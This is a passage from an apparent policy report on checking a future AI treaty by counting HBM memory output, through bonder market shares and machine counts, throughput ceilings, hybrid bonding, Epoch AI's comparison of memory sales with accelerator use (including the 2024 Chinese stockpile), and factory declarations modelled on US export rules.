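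| Vendor | Share of HBM bonder revenue | Implied sales, nine months | Known HBM customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanmi, South Korea | 71.2% | $248 million | SK Hynix, Micron |
| SEMES, South Korea | 13.1% | $46 million | Samsung, its parent |
| ASMPT, Singapore | 5.6% | $19 million | SK Hynix |
| Yamaha Robotics, Japan | 5.6% | $19 million | Samsung, through the Shinkawa brand |
| All others | 4.5% | $16 million | |

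The last row has to cover South Korea's Hanwha Semitech, Japan's Toray and any Chinese vendors that TechInsights tracks. In February 2026, Digital Today (2026) still put Hanmi's share at 71.2 percent, but its share for all of 2025 may have been lower. Hanmi's total revenue halved to 83 billion won in the fourth quarter, when SK Hynix also placed an order with ASMPT.

Higher figures for Hanmi's share describe a narrower market. In April 2025, TrendForce relayed a figure of 90 percent from the Chosun Daily, but it covers only bonders for HBM3E and is best read as a vendor's claim about its strongest product. Hanmi cannot have had 90 percent of the market for all HBM bonders in 2025, since SEMES alone had 13 percent of sales. An estimate from about mid-2024 put Hanmi at 65 percent.

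ASMPT believes it has the world's largest installed base of thermocompression bonders. Hanmi's lead could also be true, because ASMPT counts machines for every kind of chip packaging. Saroha puts 2025 sales of all thermocompression bonders at about $850 million. Sales of bonders for HBM would have reached about $460 million if they had continued at their nine-month pace, so perhaps half of the market by value went to other uses.

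### How many machines there are

No public list of bonders exists. The counts below come from the Korean press, mostly through TrendForce. The SK Hynix figures are from TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025), except the last row, which is from 장 (2026), *한미반도체, SK하이닉스와 442억원 규모 HBM4용 TC본더 공급 계약*.

| Machines | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| SEMES deliveries to Samsung | nearly 100 | year to about mid-2024 |
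| Hanmi deliveries to Micron | dozens | 2024 |
| SK Hynix order from ASMPT, for HBM3E | dozens | October 2024 |
| Micron order from Hanmi | about 50 | early 2025 |
| SK Hynix order from ASMPT, for HBM4 | 7, with two heads each | November 2025 |
| SK Hynix bonders in use for HBM4 | about 50, half from ASMPT | December 2025 |
| SK Hynix order expected for HBM4 | about 100 | March 2026 |
| SK Hynix order from Hanmi, for HBM4 | undisclosed, worth 44.2 billion won | June 2026 |

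A supplier's market share is a poor guide to how many of its machines are in use. ASMPT had under 6 percent of sales in the first three quarters of 2025, but it made about half of the HBM4 bonders working at SK Hynix at the end of that year. SK Hynix ordered dozens of machines from ASMPT in October 2024, which may explain part of the difference if ASMPT booked those sales before 2025.

The June 2026 order is public because Hanmi had to file it with the stock exchange, and the filing gives the order's value but not the number of machines. Estimating that number requires a price per machine, and prices vary widely. The seven ASMPT machines cost about 4 billion won each, or $2.7 million at the exchange rate in Hanmi's announcement. MarketPublishers gives an average of $1.2 million for HBM bonders in 2024, but the figure comes from an advertisement for a market study, which is a weak source.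 *Besi’s balancing act to secure its leading position in hybrid bonding* (Raaijmakers, 2025) reports that the Dutch vendor Besi sold five thermocompression bonders for $20 million, an average of $4 million each, but does not link them to HBM.

SK Hynix's June order would buy 11 machines at ASMPT's price and about 25 at the 2024 average. Hanmi's nine months of sales could represent 92 machines or 206, depending on the price assumed. Estimating the number of machines from revenue can therefore be wrong by a factor of more than two, even before making assumptions about their speed.

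MarketPublishers also puts total sales for 2024 at 152 machines, which looks low. That year, SK Hynix signed a contract worth about $108 million with Hanmi, enough for 90 machines at the average price. SEMES delivered nearly 100 in a 12-month period that overlapped 2024, and Micron received dozens.

The capacity of the vendors' factories is no better a guide. In 2024 Hanmi's newest plant could build 264 bonders a year, and the company planned to raise that to 420 in 2025, according to KED Global's *Hanmi Semiconductor eyes $1.5 billion sales in 2026*. Even at the low price of $1.2 million per machine, its sales in the first three quarters of 2025 work out to only about 275 machines a year.

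All these problems come from working with public information. A treaty could require each vendor to declare every machine it has sold, with its serial number, number of heads and destination. For the established vendors, the list would cover hundreds of large machines, which are far easier to check than millions of stacks.

### From machines to a ceiling

Each placement adds one DRAM die, and the base die is already on the wafer underneath. The upper limit on output is therefore

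stacks ≤ machines × placements per hour × hours run ÷ DRAM dies per stack

The vendors' published material doesn't give a speed for current HBM bonders. In 2014 Colosimo and colleagues put the industry standard at 300 to 400 dies an hour for a machine with two heads. They expected their new design to reach 1,000 to 2,000, with a theoretical limit a little above 3,000. In January 2022 SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel and colleagues' work, gave 500 to 1,000 dies an hour for advanced thermocompression machines in general. The example below assumes 1,000 dies an hour, then 500 and 2,000.

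If SK Hynix ran its 50 HBM4 bonders every hour of a 30-day month (720 hours), at 1,000 placements an hour each, they would place 36 million dies, enough for 3.0 million stacks of 12. The last column adds the 100 machines that TrendForce expected SK Hynix to order in March 2026.

| Placements per hour | 50 machines | 150 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5 million stacks | 4.5 million stacks |
| 1,000 | 3.0 million stacks | 9.0 million stacks |
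| 2,000 | 6.0 million stacks | 18.0 million stacks |

At the yields assumed in the wafer calculation, SK Hynix's reported 150,000 to 200,000 wafers a month would make roughly 4 to 5.5 million stacks of all generations. With 150 machines each placing 1,000 dies an hour, its HBM4 bonders alone could stack more dies than those wafers supply.

The limit in gigabytes does not depend on stack height. With 24-gigabit dies, the 36 million placements come to 108 million GB whether the factory builds 4.5 million 8-high stacks, 3.0 million 12-high or 2.25 million 16-high. Inspectors could therefore set a machine limit without knowing a factory's mix of stack heights, as long as they knew the dies' capacity.

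A ceiling is useful to a treaty because it limits how much a maker could be hiding. If SK Hynix declared 2.0 million HBM4 stacks a month from the 50 machines, it could be hiding up to 1.0 million more at the assumed speed, or up to 4.0 million more at double that speed. Narrowing the range of speeds would help more than a perfect count of machines, and inspectors could do it by timing a bonder for an afternoon.

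Published industry-wide figures suggest that bonders average well under 1,000 placements an hour over a year. TrendForce expected shipments of about 30 billion gigabits of HBM in 2026. With 24-gigabit dies and a stacking yield of 88.6 percent, that requires about 118 million placements a month, which 163 machines could make by running nonstop at 1,000 an hour. Vendors seem to have sold between 280 and 440 HBM bonders from the start of 2024 to September 2025. This estimate uses MarketPublishers' low figure for 2024 and divides TechInsights' 2025 sales by the two lower prices. If those machines made all the placements, each would average 370 to 580 an hour. Including older machines and those sold since would lower the average further.

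The estimate is rough, but a gap of this size is plausible. Film bonding is slow, machines stop for maintenance and product changes, and makers buy them months before they are needed for production. A ceiling based on a machine's rated speed might be twice the real output or more.

### What the ceiling leaves out

SK Hynix had bought bonders from Hanwha but was not using them for HBM4 in December 2025, according to TrendForce. Patel and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that the company's first ASMPT machines, a batch from the previous autumn, did not work for 12-high HBM3E. By December, SK Hynix was crediting ASMPT's machines with helping to bring that product into mass production. Either engineers solved the problem in between or one of the accounts is wrong. A register of purchases would have listed all these machines throughout, whether or not they were working or in use.

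Failed stacks use up placements too. At a stacking yield of 88.6 percent, 2.7 million of the 3.0 million stacks in the example are good. If a factory removes and replaces a bad die, the extra placement doesn't increase its output.

Other kinds of packaging use similar machines. In July 2026, ASMPT received orders for more than 50 thermocompression bonders from contract packaging companies, which will use them to attach AI processors to substrates, according to Evertiq's *ASMPT secures orders for more than 50 chip-to-substrate bonding tools* (2026). That is as many as SK Hynix was using for HBM4 in December 2025. Hanmi has also started to supply a Taiwanese foundry with bonders for AI processors. 이 (2026), in *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보*, reported that the buyer and the size of the order were secret, and that the order was probably just below the level at which Hanmi would have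 to disclose it. A count based on public filings would miss that sale, while one based on Hanmi's total revenue would include it and might wrongly count it as HBM capacity.

Upgrades change a machine's speed without changing its serial number. The increase that Colosimo and colleagues reported, from a few hundred dies an hour to more than a thousand, came largely from a bond head that heated and cooled faster. Eitan promises that new heaters will speed up the cycle of ASMPT's machines again. Speed also depends on the number of heads, so a register should record how many heads each machine has and their model.

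Second-hand sales are a different kind of gap, because a vendor's order book shows only the first buyer. A memory maker that replaces its bonders for a new generation could sell the old ones to a company that inspectors do not know about. An old bonder might align chips too poorly for 16-high HBM4 but well enough for an 8-high stack of an earlier generation. The register would therefore have to track each machine until someone scrapped it.

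### Hanmi, SK Hynix and the need for service

A dispute in 2025 showed how much a memory maker depends on its bonder vendor after the sale. Hanmi was SK Hynix's only supplier of HBM bonders until late 2024. SK Hynix then began buying from ASMPT and Hanwha, and allegedly paid Hanwha a higher price, although Hanwha's machines were not yet used to make Nvidia's HBM. In December 2024 Hanmi sued Hanwha over patents.

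In April 2025 Hanmi recalled about 60 engineers who supported its machines at SK Hynix's factories. Observers widely took this as a protest against SK Hynix's orders with Hanwha. Patel and colleagues thought that without this support SK Hynix would have had to stop shipping its main products within months, if not weeks. Hanwha's machines had not arrived, and Samsung and Micron could not have made up the shortfall quickly. SK Hynix then placed a small order with Hanmi, apparently to placate it, and the engineers went back.

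The estimate of weeks or months is the analysts' judgement, and the dispute ended before the estimate was tested. But SK Hynix's behaviour supports it. The company, which has half of the world's HBM revenue, gave an order to a supplier that had just walked out. It would hardly have done so if its own technicians could have kept the machines running.

SK Hynix has since reduced its dependence on Hanmi and now gets about half of its HBM4 bonders from ASMPT, but those need service too. The patent dispute continues. In May 2025 Hanwha asked for Hanmi's patents to be declared invalid, that autumn it filed a countersuit, and in July 2026 the two companies were arguing in a Seoul court, according to Wang (2026), in *Hanmi, Hanwha clash in court over HBM equipment patents*.

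A treaty could use this dependence to check the register. A vendor whose engineers regularly visit a machine knows where it is and can tell roughly how heavily it is used from how quickly heads and other parts wear out. If a maker declared that 20 of its bonders were idle while the vendor was replacing their parts at the usual rate, inspectors would have a reason to visit. The buyer of a secretly resold machine would also need a source of parts and expertise. The quarrel also suggests that a vendor and its customer would not easily agree on a false story, since each has its own interests to protect.

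This check is weakest at Samsung, for the same reason as the base-die count. SEMES is a Samsung subsidiary, so its sales and service records come from inside the same group. Samsung has also bought bonders from Toray and Shinkawa in Japan, whose records would be independent. However, TrendForce reports that both Korean memory makers have been trying to rely less on foreign equipment.

### Hybrid bonding and its delays

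A register of thermocompression bonders could become incomplete if memory makers switch to hybrid bonding, which joins dies without solder bumps. The surfaces to be joined have copper pads set into an insulating layer. A factory polishes both surfaces extremely flat and presses them together so that the insulation sticks, then heats them so that the copper pads expand and fuse.

The main benefit for HBM is a thinner stack. In the SK Hynix stack that Lee and colleagues described, bumps held the dies 15 micrometres apart. Sixteen such gaps would take up 240 micrometres, almost a third of the 775-micrometre height that the HBM4 standard allows. Without gaps, a maker could use that space for more dies, or for thicker ones that warp less.

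The industry has expected to switch to hybrid bonding for years but keeps postponing it. In late 2024, TrendForce wrote in a note reposted by TechPowerUp that the three makers were considering hybrid bonding for 16-high HBM4 and had decided to use it for 20-high HBM5. By August 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, discussion had shifted from using it in HBM4 to using it in the successor, HBM4E. They attribute much of the delay to JEDEC, which raised the permitted stack height from 720 to 775 micrometres, making room for 16 layers with ordinary bumps. Eitan reports that ASMPT and a major HBM supplier have used thermocompression to build a 16-high sample within the limit.

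JEDEC would find it harder to raise the height limit again, because a stack has to be as tall as the processor beside it and a standard wafer is 775 micrometres thick. Patel and colleagues suggest that packagers could raise the processor to match a taller stack, but this would lengthen the wiring between it and the memory. They expect that stacks will either stop at 16 layers or need even thinner dies and smaller gaps to reach 20.

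In August, Chiang (2026) reported in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* that process difficulties and cost could delay hybrid bonding beyond its expected start with HBM5. The 300°C in the headline probably refers to the step that fuses the copper, since Saroha also lists high heating temperatures among the main challenges of hybrid bonding. Dishing happens during polishing, when the soft copper wears down slightly below the insulation around it. If the copper pads sit too low, they may not meet. An and Zhao (2026), writing for the equipment maker Applied Materials in *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, confirm that leading HBM still uses bumps and that even slight unevenness reduces the yield of hybrid bonds.

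Current estimates for hybrid bonding in HBM range from 2029 to 2031. Digital Today reports that mass production of the taller stacks that Hanmi's next hybrid bonder would serve is expected to start in 2029, and Saroha lists HBM5 among the uses of hybrid bonding in 2031. Yu (2026) reports in *SK hynix hybrid bonding push signals next phase of HBM packaging race* that SK Hynix is nonetheless preparing early.

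Hanmi is developing both hybrid and thermocompression bonders. It plans to show a prototype of its second hybrid bonder at the end of 2026 and to open a factory for such machines in the first half of 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *한미반도체, '창사 최대' 8공장 추진…AI 반도체 슈퍼사이클 선제 대응*. Because hybrid bonding is delayed, it is also developing a "wide" thermocompression bonder for HBM5 and HBM6. That machine is late too. Hanmi planned to present it in the second half of 2026, but Chiang (2026), in *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch*, gives a launch date of 2027. A register of thermocompression bonders would therefore probably cover nearly all HBM for the next few years.

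### What a switch would do to the register

How hybrid bonding affects a count depends on which of its two forms the makers choose. In die-to-wafer bonding, a machine picks up tested dies and places them one at a time, as machines do today. The formula for the ceiling still works, but with different machines and speeds. Besi is aiming for more than 5,000 dies an hour, according to Quartr's *BE Semiconductor Industries (BESI) Investor presentation summary*. Fifty machines at that speed could build 15 million 12-high stacks a month, five times the earlier figure. Besi had installed more than 150 hybrid bonding systems by 2026, and the register would have to include them even though hybrid bonding is now used mainly for processors and other chips.

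Wafer-to-wafer bonding joins two whole wafers before they are cut into dies. One operation bonds hundreds of pairs of dies, so counting placements no longer measures output. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (2026) reports that this method has the highest throughput and the best alignment, and lists HBM among the products that suit it, because the wafers in a memory stack have identical layouts and similar yields.

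Yield makes this doubtful for tall stacks. Joining whole wafers joins bad dies along with good ones, which makers now avoid by testing dies before stacking them. Even if 95 percent of dies worked, only 54 percent of twelve-high stacks would have no bad dies. Makers would need far better front-end yields, or designs that tolerate a dead layer. Saroha expects HBM5 to use die-to-wafer bonding and reserves wafer-to-wafer bonding for camera sensors, flash memory and a future kind of DRAM. If makers did adopt wafer-to-wafer bonding for HBM, inspectors would have to register wafer bonders and separate the HBM work from the camera-sensor and flash work that factories already use them for.

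Hybrid bonding would also give inspectors more equipment to look for. Applied Materials' *Hybrid Bonding at Scale* describes a system that combines a Besi bonder with equipment for cleaning the surfaces, treating them with plasma and measuring their alignment. A factory that bought separate machines would still need all these functions, plus very precise polishing. Much of this equipment has other uses in chip factories, so finding it would be weaker evidence of HBM production than finding a bonder.

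After a switch, the old thermocompression bonders could still stack 12 or 16 dies with bumps. The leading makers would have less use for them, so many might come up for sale at low prices. A register that dropped these machines at the switch would stop covering them just when newcomers might be able to afford them.

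## Checking the count against the accelerators that use the memory

Wafers, base dies and bonders show how much memory the makers can produce. An outsider can check that figure by adding up the memory in known accelerators, because nearly all HBM goes into accelerators. If the makers sold far more memory than the known accelerators contain, someone else must be using or storing the rest.

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI launched a dataset that makes this comparison for every quarter of 2024 and 2025. It is the best public attempt so far. It covers the four leading American accelerator designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) and measures HBM in dollars, because public estimates of the market's size are in dollars.

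### How Epoch compares sales with use

To estimate supply, Epoch takes one maker's HBM revenue and scales it up:

world HBM sales = maker's HBM revenue ÷ maker's share of the HBM market

The shares come from Counterpoint Research. The revenue is harder to determine because the makers don't consistently report HBM separately. SK Hynix said HBM made up about 30 percent of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40 percent in the fourth, according to Epoch AI. Micron said its HBM revenue passed $1 billion in its second fiscal quarter of 2025, grew by nearly half in the third and reached nearly $2 billion in the fourth.

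In the third quarter of 2025, for example, SK Hynix's DRAM revenue was $13.7 billion, according to Counterpoint Research's *SK hynix tops DRAM market for three consecutive quarters* (2025). If HBM was again 40 percent of that, the company sold about $5.5 billion of it. Counterpoint gave SK Hynix 57 percent of the HBM market at the time, which would make the whole market about $9.6 billion, close to Epoch's figure of $9.5 billion.

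Micron's high-bandwidth memory revenue can also be used to estimate the size of the market, but its fiscal quarters end about a month before the calendar ones. Counting April and May 2025 at the earlier fiscal quarter's monthly rate and June at the later one's gives about $1.67 billion for the calendar quarter. Counterpoint Research's *Samsung, SK Hynix rally on partnership with OpenAI for Stargate project* puts Micron's share at 21 percent, which implies a market of $7.9 billion, the same as Epoch's estimate. Without the calendar correction, the result would be $7.1 billion.

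Epoch also checks that its quarterly estimates add up to the annual totals Micron has stated, about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. The estimates rise from $2.5 billion in early 2024 to $11.2 billion in late 2025, falling only at the start of 2025, from $7.5 billion to $6.5 billion.

The other half of the comparison is the memory that accelerators use:

HBM used = accelerators made × gigabytes in each × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

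The last term, packaging yield, covers the memory lost when a package fails. A million H200s with 141 GB each would account for $1.89 billion of HBM at $13 a gigabyte and a packaging yield of 97 percent. The number of accelerators comes from another Epoch dataset, which estimates chip sales partly from the designers' revenue.

A packaging plant uses the memory about eight weeks before the designer sells the accelerator. Epoch therefore counts two-thirds of the memory in each quarter's accelerator sales as used in the previous quarter and one-third as used in the same quarter.

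Sales figures also exclude accelerators that a company has built but not yet sold. In January 2026 Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory, and its accounts do not show how much of that was accelerators. Epoch assumes that 70 to 80 percent was for data-centre processors, that HBM made up about half of their raw materials by value, and that about 70 percent of the unfinished units already contained memory. It then divides the value of the chips by an estimated production cost to estimate the number of units.

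Epoch also adds back accelerators that export restrictions left unsold. These include 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H20s and about 700,000 H200s that Reuters reported in stock at the end of 2025. Epoch makes no inventory adjustment for Google and Amazon, whose manufacturing partners hold the unfinished chips, so it probably understates how much memory those two companies use.

### The memory without a known user

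Epoch found that the four designers used about $31.5 billion of HBM in 2025, or 90 percent of the market. In 2024 they used $12.1 billion, or 66 percent. Some of the remainder went to companies Epoch does not track, such as Microsoft, Meta and Huawei, and some probably sat in warehouses. Some may also be an error in the estimates, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the remainder each of these explains.

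In the fourth quarter of 2024, about 36 percent of supply, or $2.65 billion out of $7.5 billion, had no known user. This was probably because of Chinese stockpiling before export controls that the United States announced on 2 December and companies had to follow by 31 December. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung directly sent 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks in the stockpile, including 7 million in the four weeks between the announcement and the deadline.

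Epoch assumes the December stacks held 16 GB each, because Huawei's Ascend 910B has 64 GB across four stacks. At $12 to $15 a gigabyte, 7 million such stacks would cost between $1.3 billion and $1.7 billion, or half to nearly two-thirds of the unattributed amount. In the next quarter, with the controls in force, the unattributed share fell to 15 percent, or $940 million.

These figures alone may not have been enough for anyone to spot the stockpile. The four designers used between 64 and 68 percent of supply throughout 2024, so about a third had no known user in every quarter. The fourth quarter stands out only in dollars, because the market was growing so fast. The unattributed amount was between about $1.6 billion and $1.8 billion in the third quarter and rose by roughly $1 billion in the fourth. That increase is less than the estimated value of Samsung's December shipments, so either other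 untracked buyers bought less or one of the estimates is wrong.

The stockpile also explains only part of the $6.3 billion of 2024 supply that has no known user in Epoch's figures. At the same prices, all 13 million stacks that China is thought to have stockpiled would have cost $2.5 billion to $3.1 billion, which leaves more than $3 billion unexplained.

The drop at the start of 2025 is better evidence. The four designers' use rose by only about $0.7 billion that quarter, while the unattributed amount fell by $1.7 billion. So American companies buying memory that had previously gone elsewhere can explain at most part of the drop. A large group of other buyers seems to have left the market.

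Samsung's accounts support this without any estimate of accelerator production. Evertiq's *Server DRAM and HBM continue to drive growth* (2025) reports that Samsung "only began concentrated HBM shipments toward the end of 2024" and puts the company's DRAM revenue for the fourth quarter at $11.25 billion. That revenue fell 19 percent to $9.1 billion in the next quarter. TrendForce (2025) attributes the fall mainly to Samsung's inability to sell HBM directly to China, along with much lower shipments of HBM3E after a redesign. The redesign makes it hard to say how much of the $2.15 billion fall came from the controls.

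TrendForce relays a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, whose sources said Huawei believed it had enough HBM in storage for a full year's production. This belief is consistent with the estimated stockpile. On the assumptions in a later report by Epoch AI, Huawei's share of that stockpile was enough for about a million Ascend 910Cs, and the company made about 800,000 accelerators of all types in 2025.

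Making seven million stacks in one month would have taken almost all of Samsung's estimated capacity, leaving little for other customers or products. TrendForce had forecast that capacity at 130,000 TSV wafers a month for 2024. With about 640 16-gigabit dies per wafer and the yields from the earlier worked example, that would make about 7.2 million 8-high stacks a month. Samsung therefore probably shipped many stacks that it had made earlier. An inspectorate that compared only December's production with December's shipments would have found a large mismatch with an innocent explanation, so a count also has to include the maker's opening and closing inventory.

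### How far the leftover can be trusted

Epoch AI describes the unattributed amount as directional and advises readers to trust annual totals over single quarters. Its figures for the fourth quarter of 2024 differ slightly between pages, with 36 percent on one and about 38 percent on another.

The unattributed amount is a small difference between two large estimates, so an error of a few percent in either estimate can change it greatly.

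Counterpoint's market shares are one source of such errors. TrendForce's revenue figures imply that SK Hynix sold about $10.5 billion of DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2024. If 40 percent of that was HBM, SK Hynix had about 56 percent of Epoch's $7.5 billion market. If its true share was 60 percent, the market was $7.0 billion, and the unattributed amount falls from $2.65 billion to $2.1 billion.

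Errors of that size are plausible. Counterpoint Research first put SK Hynix's share for the second quarter of 2025 at 62 percent and Samsung's at 17, and now puts them at 64 and 15. Shares also change quickly, and SK Hynix lost several points that quarter after holding 70 percent in the first, according to Counterpoint's *SK Hynix Takes Top Spot For First Time on Continued HBM Demand* (2025).

That 70 percent figure can also be used to check the quarter after the controls. Asia Business Daily's *HBM Accounts for Over Half of SK Hynix's DRAM Operating Profit* (2025), which also cites Counterpoint, reports that HBM made up 44 percent of SK Hynix's DRAM sales. TrendForce puts the company's DRAM revenue at $9.72 billion, which implies about $4.3 billion of HBM sales. Dividing that by 70 percent gives a total market of $6.1 billion, 6 percent below Epoch's $6.5 billion. Using the lower total reduces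 the unattributed share from 15 percent to 9 percent.

This kind of error is unlikely to explain the drop between the two quarters. For the fourth quarter's unattributed share to be 15 percent as well, SK Hynix would need to have had about 73 percent of the market, 17 points more than Epoch's figures imply. So Chinese buyers, or someone else outside the four designers, very probably bought much more HBM in late 2024 than in early 2025, though the size of the difference is uncertain by hundreds of millions of dollars.

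Annual figures have the same weakness, though Epoch considers them more reliable. The table starts from Epoch's 2025 estimates and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | HBM without a known user in 2025 | Share of market |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.6 billion | 10% |
| Market of $36 billion, as Goldman Sachs estimated | $4.5 billion | 13% |
| Memory prices 10% higher | $0.5 billion | 1% |
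| Memory prices 10% lower | $6.8 billion | 19% |
| TrendForce's shares for the four designers | $1.8 billion | 5% |

TrendForce estimates that Nvidia consumed 68 percent of HBM in 2025, AMD 10 percent, Google 9 percent and Amazon 8 percent. Epoch's figures are 69, 7, 8 and 6 percent. The two sources agree closely on Nvidia's share, but TrendForce leaves 5 percent for all other buyers and Epoch leaves 10 percent. They therefore differ by a factor of two on the share that matters most in a search for hidden memory.

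The price matters because it affects only the demand side, since supply is already in dollars. In its breakdown of accelerator costs for the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI puts memory at 63 percent of the total, or 60 to 67 percent if only the cost of memory varies. That range implies a memory cost between about 12 percent below and 19 percent above the central estimate, so an error of 10 percent would fall within Epoch's range.

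Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs, and in about 5 percent of them the four designers used more HBM in 2025 than the makers sold, which is impossible. That 5 percent may be too low. Epoch AI's earlier version of the comparison drew each input independently, which lets errors cancel out, but errors would add up if the analysts behind the price estimates all made the same mistake. Still, the earlier version also found that the four designers had used over 90 percent of supply, even though it used a different time window and different inventory assumptions.

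Uncertainty about inventory matters most at the end of the dataset. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the four designers used 97 percent of supply, leaving about $0.3 billion. Under Epoch's assumptions about Nvidia's raw materials, the company could have stored between $0.8 billion and $2.1 billion of HBM, and Epoch assigns 70 percent of that to the same quarter. The range for Nvidia's inventory that quarter is therefore about $0.9 billion wide, roughly three times the supply left for all other buyers.

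Even a small percentage left over is a lot of memory. At $15 a gigabyte, the $3.6 billion left over in 2025 would buy 240 million GB, as much as 3 million H100s hold. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts to apply at the amount of memory in 16 H100s.

### What kind of diversion it could reveal

The 2024 stockpile was an easy test because Samsung made most of the sales before the controls took effect and had no obvious reason to keep them out of its revenue. These sales therefore added to the supply side of the comparison but not to the four designers' use. If a maker sold stacks secretly and left them out of its accounts, neither side would include them and the comparison would still balance. The comparison can reveal declared memory that goes to an unknown user, but inspectors would need the wafer, base-die or bonder counts to detect undeclared production.

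This check would also miss small diversions, because they would fall within its margin of error. Epoch has used unusual rises in the revenue of two Samsung distributors to try to estimate how much HBM smugglers took to China in 2025, and it calls the result highly speculative. The memory it assigns to Huawei would have been enough for about 150,000 accelerators. At $15 a gigabyte, that memory would have cost about $360 million, only a tenth of that year's unattributed amount.

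The comparison is also slow. Epoch published it more than a year after the stockpiling. Epoch later estimated that Huawei had used about 73 percent of its share of the stockpile by the end of 2025. In late November 2026, the data still ended with the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Outsiders can't avoid part of the delay. Because of the eight-week lag, most of the memory that plants use in one quarter appears in the next quarter's accelerator sales, which companies report several weeks after that quarter ends. Inspectors who received monthly figures from the makers and the packaging plants could work much faster.

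### How many stacks $35 billion buys

The table converts the $35 billion at $12 to $15 a gigabyte, the range Epoch applied to the older memory in the Chinese stockpile. TrendForce's price before the increase expected in 2027 is $1.67 a gigabit, or $13.36 a gigabyte, which is within that range.

| Price per gigabyte | If all stacks held 16 GB | If all held 24 GB | If all held 36 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
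| $12 | 182 million stacks | 122 million stacks | 81 million stacks |
| $15 | 146 million stacks | 97 million stacks | 65 million stacks |

The highest number is 2.8 times the lowest. Most of the HBM sold in 2025 was probably HBM3E, which comes in stacks of 24 or 36 GB, and leaving out the 16 GB column narrows the range to 65–122 million. A mix of sizes would fall within that range, but nobody outside the companies can say where because the makers do not publish how many 8-high and 12-high stacks they sell.

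The range is much narrower in gigabytes, from 2.3 billion to 2.9 billion, because stack size no longer matters. The three makers' reported capacity for 2025 totals about 365,000 wafers a month, which would produce 4.4 billion GB a year with the yields in the worked example and 24-gigabit dies. Sales were therefore 53 to 67 percent of what that capacity could have supplied.

Some gap is expected because capacity was growing during the year. At the lower yield that Micron's trade ratio suggests, the wafers would supply only about 3.7 billion GB. The wafer count and the dollar count are then consistent in that neither rules out the other, but comparing them is too imprecise to reveal a discrepancy of a few hundred million gigabytes.

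### Memory estimates that start from accelerators

Epoch AI estimates that the accelerators shipped worldwide since 2022 have a total memory bandwidth of 70 million TB a second, and that this total is growing 4.1-fold a year. It starts with its estimates of how many accelerators Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei have shipped, then multiplies the number of each model by that model's bandwidth. The calculation uses no data from the memory makers, so it is not an independent measure of the memory supply. If the shipment estimates leave out some accelerators, the bandwidth total leaves out their memory too.

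Working in this direction also requires knowing each accelerator's exact model. Nvidia's financial reports combine the H100 and H200, both from the Hopper generation. The H100 has 80 GB of memory and the H200 has 141 GB, so a million Hoppers could hold anywhere from 80 million to 141 million GB.

Epoch models the switch from one to the other as an S-shaped curve fitted to six pieces of public evidence. Four of these are rough estimates of the H200's share in successive quarters, drawn largely from TrendForce's reports on Nvidia's shipments. The last column below shows what each share means for memory.

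| Quarter | H200s as a share of Hoppers | Memory in a million Hoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | about 5% | 83 million GB |
| Q3 2024 | about 25% | 95 million GB |
| Q4 2024 | about 55% | 114 million GB |
| Q1 2025 | about 85% | 132 million GB |

The same number of accelerators thus held almost 60 percent more memory in early 2025 than it had nine months before.

The other two pieces of evidence are totals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hoppers through October 2025, a figure Epoch takes to exclude China. Epoch also infers that Nvidia had made about 2 million H200s, from an American rule of January 2026 that capped H200 exports to China at half of cumulative US sales and a Bloomberg report that up to 1 million might go there. This indirect estimate roughly matches another of 1.3 million shipped and 700,000 still in stock.

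If the H200 share in the fourth quarter of 2024 was 45 or 65 percent instead of 55, the estimate of the Hoppers' memory would change by only about 5 percent. Epoch also varied its assumptions about which versions of other chips customers bought, and got a total bandwidth of 68 million to 75 million TB a second. An inspector could ask Nvidia for its sales by model instead of estimating them.

The demand side of the HBM comparison uses the same accelerator sales estimates as the bandwidth total, so the total cannot confirm it. Only the makers' revenue provides an outside check. The comparison can also test the sales estimates themselves, which Epoch lists as one purpose of the component data. If the estimated accelerators needed more memory than the makers had sold, Epoch would know that it had counted too many accelerators or assumed too much memory in each.

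All these estimates track memory only until it ships, and Epoch warns that some accelerators may never enter service. Freed and colleagues write that some Samsung memory reportedly reached China in late 2024 and early 2025 inside simple packages, from which buyers could recover it for reuse. A stack is therefore not always used in the product it ships in.

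## Declarations and inspections at the factories

The makers have far better figures than any public estimate. An agreement could require them to declare those figures and let inspectors check them.

### From a declaration to a checked count

The maker first declares its HBM sites, its bonders and its opening stocks, including dies, base dies, and finished and unfinished stacks. Without an opening figure, inspectors could not tell new production from stored stacks, such as those Samsung probably shipped in December 2024. Similarly, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) says that data centre inspectors need a record of what should be at a site before they can confirm that it is there.

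Each stack gets an identity at final test, and its entry should give its generation, height, gigabits per die and whether it passed. A printed serial number is easy to fake. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that basic serial numbers on AI chips would not withstand a determined cheat. It suggests a secret digital key or a physical irregularity that nobody can copy, and estimates that either would take one to three years to introduce. In an HBM stack, the best place for such an identity would be the base die, because it already contains control circuits.

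The maker then records every transfer. The United States already has a similar rule for loose HBM. *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, lets approved exporters ship some stacks to packaging plants, but not to distributors. A Census Bureau notice to exporters, *New BIS License Type C71*, explains that stacks must go directly to the packaging plant to prevent diversion. If the plant's owner is not from the United States or certain friendly countries, the plant must return the finished accelerators to the exporter, which checks that they contain as many stacks as it sent. A gap of more than 1 percent is a "red flag" that stops further shipments, and an exporter that cannot explain the gap must report it to BIS within 60 days.

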